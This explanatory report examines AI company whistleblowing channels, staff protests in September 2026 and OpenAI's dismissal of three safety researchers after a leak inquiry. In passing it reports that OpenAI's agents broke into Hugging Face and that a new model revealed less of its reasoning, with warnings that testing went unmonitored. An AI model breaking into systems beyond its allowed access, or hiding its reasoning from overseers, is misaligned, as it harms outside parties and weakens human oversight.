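| Staff were afraid | People know where to report but expect to suffer for it; some describe unreported breaches when they leave |
| Staff preferred open discussion | Meeting notes and chat logs show people raising breaches and managers responding |

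A company may find it hard to tell whether employees avoid an anonymous channel out of fear or because they prefer open discussion, and both could be true at once. An employee who says she would rather talk to her manager may trust her manager, or may think an anonymous report would look hostile if anyone traced it to her.

The most useful figure would probably be the number of breaches that nobody reported and the company found in some other way. Anthropic's October 2024 compliance review found four shortfalls, including evaluations that finished three days late. The company could say how many of these shortfalls employees had already reported through the channel. If they had reported none, the lack of reports couldn't be explained by a lack of breaches. Staff might still have had a good reason not to report, such as thinking that three days didn't matter.

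AIWI also wants to know the share of reports that are anonymous, which it treats as a sign of trust. But a high share could mean either that staff are afraid to give their names or that they trust the platform to protect them. AIWI also asks for data on how satisfied reporters are with the process and how often they appeal. These figures would be more informative, though they leave out everyone who decided not to report.

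### The staff protests of September 2026

There is good evidence that many AI staff discuss their fears openly with one another. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished. The article drew on a dozen employees at several companies, who described conversations in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six said some workers were urging top executives to pause development.

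Staff had also begun to organise. Over the summer, 1,386 people signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, guessed that the signatories were 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. Two days after Coxon resigned, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments".

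Most of this is weak evidence about whether staff trust the reporting channels, because the protesters objected to the pace of development. Coxon feared that models were improving faster than companies could control them. He could fear this and still believe that Anthropic had followed every rule in its RSP, in which case he had no breach to report. OpenAI's Integrity Line would accept his concern, but its Compliance team could reply that the right people had already considered it. No compliance team can order an industry-wide slowdown, so people who wanted one had to seek it by other means, even if they trusted the channel.

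The Coalition's aim is closer to what the channels are for, but it is weak evidence that staff distrust them. If staff were confident that reporting a broken commitment would fix it, they would have less need for a group to hold companies to their commitments. But a group can also use leverage that a report doesn't have. Mishkin encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage, and a hundred researchers who might leave together have more of it than one anonymous reporter.

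Speaking openly also brought quick results. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down if its rivals did too, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. The executives may have wanted to say this anyway, but an employee who saw it happen might reasonably have decided that a public post was more effective than a web form.

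### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Three weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Wang and two other researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR while it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

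The dismissals came out of an inquiry into a leak. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's security team later called in the three researchers, among others, and asked to see their personal phones, according to a Wall Street Journal reconstruction republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The team found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. A week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings.

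Each researcher gives a different reason. The table draws on the Journal's account and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He did not leak the company's intellectual property |
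| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, and reported it when she opened a sensitive email by mistake |

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, after they published a letter about their dismissals, OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It added that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It did not say what the information was or who had received it. OpenAI later told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

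Critics judged OpenAI on the first day, before the researchers had published their side. Representative Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", and the head of Guardrails Alliance, a political group that campaigns on AI, said the company was punishing insiders for their warnings, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

The word "whistleblowers" does not quite fit the researchers' own account, because they say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Balesni told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it. In their letter, the three say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.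 If their account is right, they were dismissed for criticism inside the company or for ordinary work with outsiders. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that the reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings took place at the same time. That pattern is suspicious, but a single leak inquiry could also have found a different violation by each person it examined. Both explanations could be true, since an inquiry that starts with staff contacts at outside safety groups will mostly examine people who worry about safety, and a company may judge a critic's violation more harshly than a loyal colleague's.

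Nobody has publicly shown that any of the three passed on confidential information. Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

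### Whether the researchers had used the Integrity Line

The Journal's detailed account of the dispute doesn't mention the Integrity Line, and it isn't publicly known whether any of the three filed a report. They did raise concerns openly. Balesni posted Greenblatt's proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist. He and others then wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak objected internally that METR might not get enough access to investigate properly.

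OpenAI recommends this route for safety concerns. An anonymous report would probably have done little to protect Balesni, because many colleagues knew his views and would have suspected him of writing it.

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two other OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, a complaint similar to those the Integrity Line was built to receive. They were told that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times. An Integrity Line report might not have changed the outcome, because the executives had already heard the warning.

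The dismissals are therefore not evidence that OpenAI retaliates against people who use the Integrity Line, but they do raise a problem for anonymity. A careful employee might file a report from her own phone instead of her work laptop, but the phone's browser could keep a record of the page and her saved password. OpenAI's assurance about metadata doesn't cover a phone she unlocks for the security team. Nothing suggests that the team looked for such reports in September, but an employee considering a report now has a reason to file it from a device she would never be asked to hand over.

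### Telling a safety organisation and telling a regulator

American law protects reports to government agencies more strongly than disclosures to private safety organisations. Suppose the engineer has a log showing that two required tests never finished. If she sends it to California's attorney general, state law protects her as long as she has reasonable cause to believe that skipping the tests broke the law, and her confidentiality agreement can't forbid the report. If she sends it to Redwood Research, which is not a protected recipient under SB 53 or section 1102.5, her employer could dismiss her for breaching the agreement, and might sue her, even if the log were genuine.

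Unlike a nonprofit, an agency can demand documents and enforce the law, though Redwood's researchers might understand the log better than a state lawyer would. A law that protected disclosures to any group calling itself a safety organisation would also be easy to abuse, for instance by someone who wanted to pass trade secrets to a competitor.

The position changes when the company itself brings in the organisation, as OpenAI did with METR. Korbak could tell METR whatever OpenAI had authorised him to share, but no more. If the company never made the limits clear, an employee might discover them only by crossing one. Greenblatt worked at Redwood, but METR had also hired him to help with its investigation, so a message to him could have been either part of the authorised work or a private conversation with an outsider.

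Under at-will employment, OpenAI may not have to prove that anyone leaked anything. SB 53 might still help the researchers if they were covered employees and OpenAI dismissed them over their internal warnings. Balesni would have to convince a court that a warning about future model designs was specific enough for the law to protect, and that it contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway, which would be hard to do without explaining what the breach of trust was.

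### After the dismissals

Korbak, Wang and Balesni say their dismissals have frightened their former colleagues. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, they wrote that the company's communications had made people "afraid to speak". Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company, and they include no numbers. But they are plausible. Even without knowing who is right, staff may become more careful because three well-known colleagues lost their jobs and nobody has fully explained why.

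Before this, OpenAI had tolerated much open criticism. Korbak had posted publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. The company says it still welcomes such debate.

Staff who remember early 2024 may doubt that OpenAI would handle their reports fairly. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, the company reportedly dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. The article also says that the investigation that returned Altman to the board that March reportedly gave employees no confidential way to share information with investigators. OpenAI opened the Integrity Line around that time, so an employee could now report similar information anonymously, but she would still have to trust the company to treat the report fairly.

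Clearer rules about what staff may tell outsiders would help, and Korbak has asked companies to write them. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems and said its employees should share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Employees can check such a list before sending a message. OpenAI has embedded researchers from METR and Redwood in a pilot project and says it will announce further partnerships, but its staff also need to know what they may tell embedded researchers.

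It is hard to predict how the dismissals will affect use of the Integrity Line. Some staff may stop reporting anything, while others may use the line for concerns they would once have posted on Slack under their own names. If the number of anonymous reports rises, OpenAI's directors should ask whether staff have come to trust the line or have stopped trusting open discussion.
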